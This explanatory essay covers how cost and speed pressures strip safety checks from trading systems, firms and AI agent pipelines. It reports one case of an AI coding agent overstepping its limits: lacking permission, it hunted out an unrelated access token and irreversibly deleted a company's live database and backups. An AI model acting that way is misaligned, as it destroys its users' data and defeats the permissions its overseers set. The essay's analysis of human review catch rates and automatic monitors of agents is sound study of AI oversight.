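Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders and process them together at a single price, for instance every tenth of a second. A firm 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than its rivals would then benefit from its speed only when news arrived in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which is 0.01% of the time. In a letter to the futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim also predicted that this design would probably make markets less prone to small flash crashes, though their main evidence concerns the cost of the race.

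*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) is the most thorough measurement of that cost. Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they show the winner of a race but not the losers. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message that the London Stock Exchange handled for 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. For the 100 largest, they found about one race per minute in each share, and these races made up about 22% of trading volume. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 microseconds, and six firms won 82% of the races.

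A typical race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would make immediate trades 17% cheaper, and that races worldwide are worth about $5 billion a year. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from one exchange, so it is much less certain than the London figures. The races cost an investor about 50p on a £10,000 trade, far less than investors had already saved from the move from human to electronic trading.

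These figures measure how much the race adds to the cost of trading and do not count accidents. A firm can buy a faster cable without giving up a safety check. But the race gave fast clients a reason to avoid their brokers' checks, and some brokers had let such clients send unchecked orders straight to exchanges.

### Risk checks before an order

The SEC's market access rule ended this practice by requiring every broker to check clients' orders. Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues studied what happened when the rule's last provision took effect in November 2011 (*Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, 2021). The checks added latency and drove some speed-dependent strategies out of the market. Firms that posted offers then had more time to update them, and trading became cheaper for everyone else.

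This is unusually good evidence that an industry can restore slack at no overall cost. Only firms whose profits depended on having no check lost money. A broker that had added the check alone might have lost those clients to a faster broker, but under the rule they could not switch to a broker without the check. However, the study measured trading costs, not how many bad orders the checks stopped, and Knight's failure came eight months after the provision took effect.

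A required check can also be easy to dismiss. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, the trader then got a pop-up containing 711 alerts, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. 65 were "hard" blocks on parts of the order, which the trader could not override. The other 646 were "soft", and the trader overrode them without having to read them all.

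The hard blocks stopped more than half of the order, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, criticised the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole order. The soft blocks failed much as approval prompts do in Claude Code, except that this trader could have dismissed hundreds of warnings at once.

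### Price bands and trading halts

A price band prevents trades at prices too far from a recent price. After the 2010 crash, the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulatory Responses to the Market Events of May 6, 2010* supported bands for American shares, and exchanges began to introduce them in 2013. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes on every exchange.

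Bands rule out absurd prices, such as a penny for a large company's share, but are less effective against a mass of wrong orders at plausible prices. Knight's own band limited orders to within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, including the 212 that caused the damage. Applying the band to those orders would have helped only in part. In 37 of the 154 affected shares, Knight did most of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. In most of the rest, the harm came from the number of orders.

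Bands can also stop trades that are not mistakes. On 24 August 2015, a day of heavy selling, they caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the pauses were in funds that hold a basket of shares, and traders find it hard to price such a fund while some of the shares it holds are not trading.

China introduced a market-wide trading halt on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. If the CSI 300 share index rose or fell by 5% in a day, trading would stop for 15 minutes, and at 7% it would stop until the next day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues recount in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the index reached both limits on two of the first four trading days.

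| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

On 7 January, investors could trade for about a minute between the two halts. The regulator suspended the system that night. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that the regulator said the halt was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good. Analysts told Fortune that the limits were too low and too close together.

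SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reports that the regulator also blamed a "magnet effect". Investors who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being unable to sell later, and their sales bring the halt closer. The harm comes from announcing the halt in advance, which lets investors act before it.

Researchers disagree about how strong this effect was. Jian and colleagues examined futures prices second by second and found that sudden jumps became more likely as the index neared a limit, but ordinary volatility and the chance of a further fall did not increase. Jumps did not become more likely in a comparison period without the halt, when the index also moved a long way. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, predict that volatility rises sharply near a limit, and report evidence for it. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because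 Jian and colleagues removed sudden jumps from their measure of volatility.

*Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?*, by contrast, found no magnet effect between China's two limits. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed its adjustment to new prices. All these studies of China rely on the same two days of halts, so they provide little evidence about a better-designed system.

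American exchanges leave more room between their limits, with the first at a 7% fall and the next at 13%. They halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Hui Chen, who led the 2024 study, asked in an MIT Sloan article whether so many pauses were necessary during a real economic shock. A pause is most useful when an error or a shortage of buyers has moved prices, as in 2010, and less useful when prices are falling because of bad news.

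### A delay of 350 microseconds

The exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, partly by sending them through a long coil of fibre-optic cable. It does not delay its own updates to certain waiting offers whose prices follow the wider market, so when the price changes elsewhere, IEX can correct these offers before a fast trader's order arrives. The delay is at least 35 times as long as the usual winning lead that Aquilina and colleagues measured in London.

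IEX's 350-microsecond delay is too short for a person to review an order, and it would not have stopped Knight's erroneous orders. It counts as slack only because IEX's software uses the time to correct a price.

American rules require exchanges to give "immediate" access to their prices, so IEX needed the SEC to accept its delay. The SEC approved the exchange in June 2016, and its staff advised that delays of less than a millisecond were too small to matter. The access requirement, which had made markets faster, thus also limited how much slack an exchange could add. In June 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed amending several of its trading rules, including the market access rule and the one that defines "immediate".

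IEX began trading as an exchange in stages, in alphabetical order of the shares' symbols. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) compares shares that had switched with shares that had not. Trading costs fell on average, and so did losses to faster traders. The results on how well prices reflected information were mixed. Becoming an exchange also changed how other firms' orders reached IEX, so IEX's access delay may not be the only cause of the improvements.

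*Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023) reviews studies of several such delays. It finds clear benefits for the exchange that adopts one but reaches no firm conclusion about the market as a whole, partly because the exchanges studied were small. IEX, for example, had about 2% of American trading. In one cited experiment, participants spent 20% less on speed when the delay did not apply to traders cancelling an offer. A delay that applied equally to everyone did not change spending, because the fastest trader still arrived first.

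Few exchanges have adopted delays, even though delays may help those that do. Aramian and Comerton-Forde suggest that exchanges fear losing high-frequency traders, who account for much of their volume and revenue. An exchange that adds a delay on its own takes that risk, which a rule covering all exchanges would remove.

### What carries over to AI agents

The most useful lesson for an agent pipeline comes from Knight's lack of a limit on the total. The refund shop normally pays $4,000 an hour. Suppose it blocked further refunds once the past hour's total reached $8,000. If a pricing error made every refund ten times too large, the block would start in under seven minutes, after about 11 bad refunds. Without the limit, the shop would have paid 50 bad refunds by the time staff noticed. The limit adds almost no latency and needs no reviewer until it is reached, but it would not catch a single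 bad refund, such as $400 for a $40 kettle.

Limits are easier to set in trading than for AI agents because software can measure every order in shares and dollars. An agent might delete a file, email a customer and change a password in one run, and there is no common unit for adding up those actions and capping the total. Exchanges can also cancel some mistaken trades for both sides afterwards, but an email can't be undone once the customer has read it.

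The comparison between trading and agent pipelines is weakest on speed. A trader who is 10 microseconds late gets nothing, but most of the agent builders that Pan and colleagues surveyed can wait minutes for a response. Most companies can therefore keep a quick automatic check without waiting for their rivals to do the same. The cost of human reviewers puts more pressure on these companies than speed does, but the trading studies did not measure that cost.

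Where a company would lose out to rivals by slowing down, it is easier to impose the same check on all of them in share trading than in most agent deployments. American share orders reach exchanges through brokers, so one rule on brokers can apply a check to everyone, and exchanges can all stop trading in a share at once. Agents work through separate databases, email accounts and company systems, so a rule for AI systems would usually have to reach each company individually. A payment service comes closest to an exchange, because it could refuse any refund larger than the original purchase for every shop that uses it. No single company could impose a similar check on everyone's emails, file deletions or code changes.

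## Incentives that remove slack and incentives that keep it

A payment service that added a check to refuse oversized refunds would pay for it, but most of the savings would go to the shops that use the service. The service therefore has only a weak reason to build one. Any decision about a check depends on who pays for it, who bears the loss it prevents and who sees it work.

### What one check is worth

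Suppose one in 10,000 actions by a company's agent is harmful and costs $50,000, so the expected loss is $5 per action. A person reads each action for 15 seconds before it runs and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones, the same share as the testers Anthropic hired. The check saves 0.136 × $5, or 68 cents per action. At $100 an hour, the reader's time costs 42 cents per action, so the company gains 26 cents per action by keeping the check.

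If customers bear half of each loss, the check saves the company only 34 cents per action. Dropping the check then benefits the company but leaves the company and its customers worse off overall. The check pays for itself for the company only if the company bears at least 61% of the loss.

| Per year | Company bears the whole loss | Company bears half |
|---|---|---|
| Loss the check saves the company | $49,600 | $24,800 |
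| Cost of the reader's time | $30,400 | $30,400 |
| Gain or loss from keeping the check | +$19,200 | −$5,600 |

Even when the check pays for itself, it looks useless to a manager who reads the records. It takes 50 minutes of reading a day and catches about one harmful action a year, with a 37% chance of catching none in any given year. It misses about six harmful actions a year.

The result also depends on how carefully the person reads. At $5 of expected loss per action, the reader must catch at least 8.3% of harmful actions to justify a 42-cent review. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session, which would make each review worth 85 cents. After 50 or more prompts they caught only about 5%, which would make each review worth 25 cents. At those rates, review would save the company money early in a session but lose money later.

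Only 0.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment got past auto mode, an automatic check, and were then refused by a tester. Adding a person to the classifier would therefore save about 3 cents per action, and would be worth the money only if a harmful action cost more than about $730,000. This threshold is rough because it rests on six commands, but it fits Anthropic's advice that people should review high-stakes changes themselves.

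All these numbers except the catch rates are invented. They also don't include the time an agent spends waiting for the reader, which could cost more than the reading. But a small company might pay more than 42 cents to avoid a $50,000 loss that could ruin it.

### Users who bear their own losses

The example suggests that a company will keep a worthwhile check if it bears the whole loss. Coding agents are a useful test of this, because the developer who answers the permission prompts often owns the files at risk. Yet Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

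Some users have regretted letting agents act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt had given the user too little information, for example by showing a command that ran a script but not what the script would do. The reports do not show how many people turned off the prompts without trouble, so they cannot be used to estimate how risky that choice was.

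*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust in the agent. A developer with a deadline weighs a definite interruption now against a loss that may never come. Making developers bear the loss is therefore not enough to keep them checking the agent's work if the interruption is much easier to notice.

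An automatic check can be more visible than the human reader in the example, who would have about one success a year to point to. At Gusto, the payroll software company, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions from mid-May 2026. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". Some of those blocks were probably false alarms, but engineers see blocks often enough to know that the check exists.

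In code review, the reviewer gives up time, the author gets credit for the finished change, and a third engineer at the same company may have to repair the system at night if it fails. So even a company that bears all its own losses can reward each of its employees for reviewing less.

### Targets for output and adoption

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that incentives often steer effort towards new functions and away from safety work, which people see as adding cost and delay. Output targets do this when they count finished work but not the faults people prevent. For example, an engineer judged on merged changes gains nothing by spending an hour reviewing a colleague's code.

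The evidence that such targets have removed checks on AI agents is circumstantial. Amazon set adoption goals while some of its changes lacked approvals, but nobody has shown that the goals caused the missing approvals. Boeing's 737 MAX is a better-documented case from another industry. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), Boeing was under pressure from a new Airbus model and modified the existing 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Modifying the 737 also spared airlines from paying for simulator training.

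The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave the software more control over the plane but let it rely on a single sensor. Comparing two sensors would have been a simple way to check for a false reading. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data led the software to push the nose down repeatedly, and both planes crashed.

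Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure caused Boeing to suppress many safety activities around this software. Boeing had argued to regulators that the system's record on a military tanker was enough evidence, although the two versions differed in important ways. The crashes killed passengers and crew, and they cost Boeing heavily because regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year. Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to keep the second check, but still left it out.

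### Savings on staff

Two companies cut or planned to cut customer-service staff in favour of AI, then changed course in 2025. One was Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had paused hiring for more than a year while it worked on AI, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. Klarna planned to invest in human support again.

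The reversal was only partial. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna would still not replace employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer-service agents. In these reports, Siemiatkowski gave no figures for the fall in quality, but his admission of a mistake in his own strategy is more credible than praise for it would have been.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service roles after introducing a voice bot, which it claimed was reducing the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union had a stake in the dispute, but according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), the bank later accepted that workloads had increased and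 that the roles were not redundant. The bank also confirmed to Information Age that its decision had been incorrect.

About a month after announcing the cuts, the bank apologised and let the affected employees choose between staying and taking voluntary redundancy. The union had taken the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, so the bank was under legal pressure as well as short of staff. These accounts don't show which mattered more.

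In both cases, companies underestimated how many people they needed, but the cases are weaker evidence about safety checks, because most customer-service staff answer routine questions and spend only part of their time correcting a bot's mistakes. Having team leaders answer calls does reduce slack in the stricter sense, because it leaves them less time for unusual cases.

The case also shows little about rarer failures. Managers who cut too far see unanswered calls pile up within days, but they get no such warning from a pricing error that happens once a year.

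Replacing staff with agents may also weaken the checks that remain. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, cites a study by Boston Consulting Group and a Boston University professor in which managers were less likely to review a document carefully if they thought an "AI employee" had produced it. A company that replaces staff with an agent and presents it as a new colleague could therefore also get less careful review from its managers.

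### Losses that fall on other people

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When its login details did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

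The agent did not have permission to do that, so it searched for an access token, a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete anything in PocketOS's account at Railway, the company that hosted the database. One command deleted the live data and the backups, and the whole episode took nine seconds.

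Railway already had a buffer against this kind of mistake. When a person deleted a volume through its website, Railway kept the data for 48 hours and offered to restore it. But when a program sent the same command through Railway's API, the deletion took effect immediately. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway explains that customers' deployment scripts relied on the API to carry out commands at once. The agent bypassed the delay because it used the API, not because Railway had removed a working delay to save money.

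Railway controlled the delay but bore little of the loss. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payments, calendars and emails. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

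Delaying permanent deletion would have cost Railway very little. If storage costs 15 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a deleted 100-gigabyte volume for 48 hours costs about a dollar. The delay would almost certainly have saved the data here, because Crane noticed the outage at once and contacted Railway within ten minutes. Unlike a confirmation prompt, a delay also works when no one spots the danger in advance.

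Railway had received a warning on 13 April, when a customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API command and lost a live database. The customer asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a thread on Railway's support forum. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. The forum's software later marked the thread as solved because it was inactive.

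Crane's complaint, by contrast, spread widely on social media. Within days, Railway had extended the 48-hour delay to its API and recovered PocketOS's data from separate disaster backups. If those backups covered every customer, as Abdelwahab writes, Railway could perhaps have recovered the earlier customer's data too. The two customers lost data through the same gap 11 days apart, and Railway closed it only after the second loss, which was public. This suggests publicity gave Railway a reason to act that it didn't have after the first loss, although a second accident would also have made the risk harder to dismiss.

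PocketOS was partly to blame because it had left a powerful token where an agent could find it. Crane says Railway gave no warning of the token's powers and offered no way to limit them. Abdelwahab replies that tokens with narrower permissions existed but admits that Railway's website did not make the right choice obvious.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, argue that an organisation can apply fewer controls itself as its agents start to interact with those of other organisations. PocketOS had the same problem with an ordinary API rather than another organisation's agent. PocketOS could have stored its token more carefully and kept a recent backup elsewhere, but only Railway could add a delay to the API.

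### No credit for prevented failures

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, studied why most companies fail to benefit from well-known methods of improving their work. They blame how a new method interacts with existing workplace pressures, not the method itself. Their theory describes a "capability trap", in which people under pressure for quick results work harder and spend less time on maintenance, improvement and learning. *The Capability Trap* explains that performance later falls, which increases the pressure and leaves even less time for those activities.

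Suppose a team spends 10% of its time maintaining its automated tests and review tools. If it stops this maintenance, it can immediately produce 11% more. But if the neglect then lowers its productivity by 2% a month, the gain will disappear after about five months, and after a year the team will produce 13% less than before. A manager who looks at the first quarter's results will conclude that the decision worked.

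In a related paper, *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman emphasise the delay between investing in an improvement and seeing the reward. They also found that much depends on what managers think has caused poor performance. A manager who blames slow reviews on lazy reviewers will demand faster reviews. If reviewers respond by skimming, output rises and the manager appears to have been right.

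That study followed one firm's attempt to improve two of its processes, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for how common the trap is. The theory also concerns productivity, where the damage eventually shows up in the results. But a safety check may prevent only one accident in ten years, so even a patient manager might never see the harm from removing it.

One remedy is to plant faults and measure how many the check catches. If the company in the first example replaced one prompt in 500 with a harmless imitation of a dangerous command, the reader would face 146 tests a year, compared with about seven real cases. The company would learn within months whether its reader caught 10% of them or 60%, and could then decide whether to keep the check without waiting for an accident.

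### How exceptions become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in a 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger. An organisation normalises deviance when it gradually accepts a practice that breaks its own safety standards because nothing has gone wrong so far. According to Barkett and colleagues' summary of the case, engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable.

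On the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters warned that cold weather could cause the seals to fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had once needed to show that a launch was safe, but NASA, under pressure from a delayed schedule, had begun requiring them to show that it was unsafe.

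In the calculation at the start of this section, a company compares the price of a check with its share of the loss and knowingly drops the check. The managers in Vaughan's account, however, sincerely believed the launch was safe. Changing who pays for an accident would have less effect on people who do not expect one.

Barkett and colleagues identify four causes that recur in such cases: production pressure, false reassurance from past success, warnings that fail to reach the people who could act on them, and outside inspectors' loss of independence. The 97 emails that Knight Capital's staff did not read are an example of the third. Barkett and colleagues apply all four to the laboratories that develop advanced AI models, but at least the first three could also affect companies that use agents.

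A trial can easily give false reassurance. If the company in the first example stopped reading its agent's actions for a 30-day trial, it would have a 55% chance of seeing no harmful action get through, compared with 60% if it kept reading them.

Researchers usually identify normalisation by looking back from a disaster, which weakens the evidence for it. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found it in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But researchers who set out to study normalisation are likely to find it, and organisations that relaxed a rule without harm attract fewer investigations. Barkett and colleagues concede that the signs they see in AI laboratories are also consistent with organisations learning from experience.

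They suggest that an organisation that is learning should change its rules when it gets new safety information, while one that is normalising deviance should change them in response to competitors. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default after months of safety tests, which points to learning, although the company also wanted its agent to run for longer. A developer who allows all commands because the prompts are annoying has no new safety information.

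### Incentives that keep slack

Some of the best evidence supports rules that bind a whole industry. The American rule on checks by brokers made trading cheaper for most participants, though the study that measured this did not count accidents.

Losses can also lead a company to restore a check, as Amazon's tighter approval rules after its outages suggest. This incentive often works only after the damage, because to act earlier the company has to imagine the loss. Knight Capital, for example, had no limit that could stop a faulty program, even though it could lose everything from one.

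Some companies put the engineers who build a service on call to repair it when it breaks, including at night. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, summed up the practice in 2006 as "you build it, you run it". An engineer who expects to be woken by a faulty change has a personal reason to test it. The reasoning is plausible and the practice has many supporters, but Amazon's outages show that it is not enough to prevent failures.

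Error budgets, which Google described in its 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, apply similar pressure to a whole team. A service with a 99.9% availability target can be unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the team has used up those minutes, it stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service is back within its target. Developers who want to release quickly therefore have a reason to protect the checks that prevent outages.

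An error budget also lets teams settle in advance an argument that safety staff might lose under pressure. But it mostly responds to frequent, measurable failures. A team that lacks a safeguard it needs only once in five years will stay within its budget until the accident, and may treat the unused minutes as permission to move faster. A 30-hour outage like PocketOS's would use up more than three years of budget. The support for error budgets comes mainly from companies' own experience, not from comparisons with similar teams that didn't use them.

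Insurance could weaken or strengthen the incentive. Suppose an insurer covers all but the first $10,000 of each $50,000 loss in the opening example. The check then saves the company 14 cents per action and the insurer 54 cents. Since the check costs the company 42 cents per action, the company will keep paying for it only if the insurer requires it for coverage or lowers the premium by at least 28 cents per action.

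An insurer is well placed to see whether a check works. A company like the one in the example has about seven harmful actions a year, but an insurer with 100 similar clients would have data on 730. Using insurers this way for AI agents is still largely a proposal. Since January 2026, standard American policy forms have let insurers exclude losses from generative AI. A company with that exclusion bears the whole loss, which in the example is enough to make the check worthwhile.

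Liability law can make a company pay for losses it could have prevented, but cloud contracts usually cap what the provider owes, often at the fees the customer has paid. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. However, it compensates individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not help a rental firm that lost its bookings. It is too early to know whether the directive will lead companies to keep more checks.

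The law can also require human oversight. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. They must be able to interpret and override the system, and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must verify critical decisions, with some exceptions for police and border control, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

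These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them as part of a simplification of the rules. Cooley, a law firm, notes that the regulation took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

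Even then, Article 14 would probably not cover most of the pipelines in the cases above. An agent that screens job applicants is likely to count as high-risk, but one that refunds a kettle or edits a company's website is not.

Enforcement could also reward nominal checks. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations can come to treat risk management as an end in itself, whether or not it reduces risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands would pass a checklist that requires only that a reviewer exist. An experiment with planted faults would reveal the low catch rate, but regulators and companies would have to pay for it.

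### The case against more slack

A company can also have too many checks. If a harmful action in the first example cost $500 instead of $50,000, the 42-cent check would save less than one cent. The reviewer's time would be better spent on a few dangerous actions or on fixing the cause of the errors. Checks can also do harm by delaying urgent work, as when a security fix waits in the same queue as a change to a button's colour.

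Managers may also hoard slack for their own benefit. A manager who controls spare staff can take on favourite projects, avoid hard choices or make a department look more important. Since it is hard to prove that a reserve will never prevent an accident, safety is a convenient reason to keep it. The nurses who hid empty beds had a better motive, but they still left other units worse off.

Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati tested how slack affects innovation in a 1996 study, *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* They surveyed 264 departments in two multinational companies. To measure slack, they asked managers how much their department's output would suffer if it lost 10% of its staff time or budget. Innovation rose with slack up to a point, then fell as slack increased further. They argue that some slack lets people experiment, but too much weakens the discipline to stop bad projects.

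The survey result is a good reason to doubt that more slack is always better, but it does not show how much slack is best for safety. The best amount for producing new ideas could be too low or too high for preventing accidents. The survey also measured general spare capacity, whereas a company can add a 48-hour delay before deletion without giving any manager extra staff or money to misuse.

### The cases compared

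For each case, the table lists the pressure and the slack that companies removed, bypassed or left out. "Did it work?" refers to evidence that the slack caught or absorbed faults, or would have.

| Case | Pressure | Slack lost or missing | Did it work? | What restored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of deployed agents | Cost of reviewers' time | Human approval of some changes to live systems | Not measured | Unclear; support for human approval rose in one survey |
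| Code review | More changes per reviewer | Reviewers' spare time and attention | Not measured | Automated reviewers and tests, in part |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Adoption targets and job cuts, with no proven link | Second approval | Probably would have stopped the deletion | Mandatory peer review after the outage |
| Amazon, 5 March 2026 | Adoption targets and job cuts, with no proven link | Formal approval, which an operator bypassed | Unknown | Two reviewers and automated checks for 90 days |
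| Claude Code | Interruptions and the wish for longer runs | Approval prompts | Seldom, in Anthropic's test | A faster automatic check |
| Parallel safety checks | Latency, especially in voice agents | The wait for a verdict | Yes, for harmful actions that the check catches and nobody can undo | Blocking checks, where developers choose them |
| Share trading | Race for speed | Brokers' checks on fast clients' orders | Accidents prevented not measured | A rule for all brokers |
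| Klarna | Staff costs | Human customer service | Yes, according to its chief executive | Lower quality, which led to some hiring |
| Commonwealth Bank | Staff costs | 45 customer-service roles, which it planned to cut | Yes, for handling calls | Rising workloads and a union dispute |
| PocketOS | Demand for immediate automated commands | 48-hour delay, missing from the API | Almost certainly would have saved the data | A public complaint after the second known loss |
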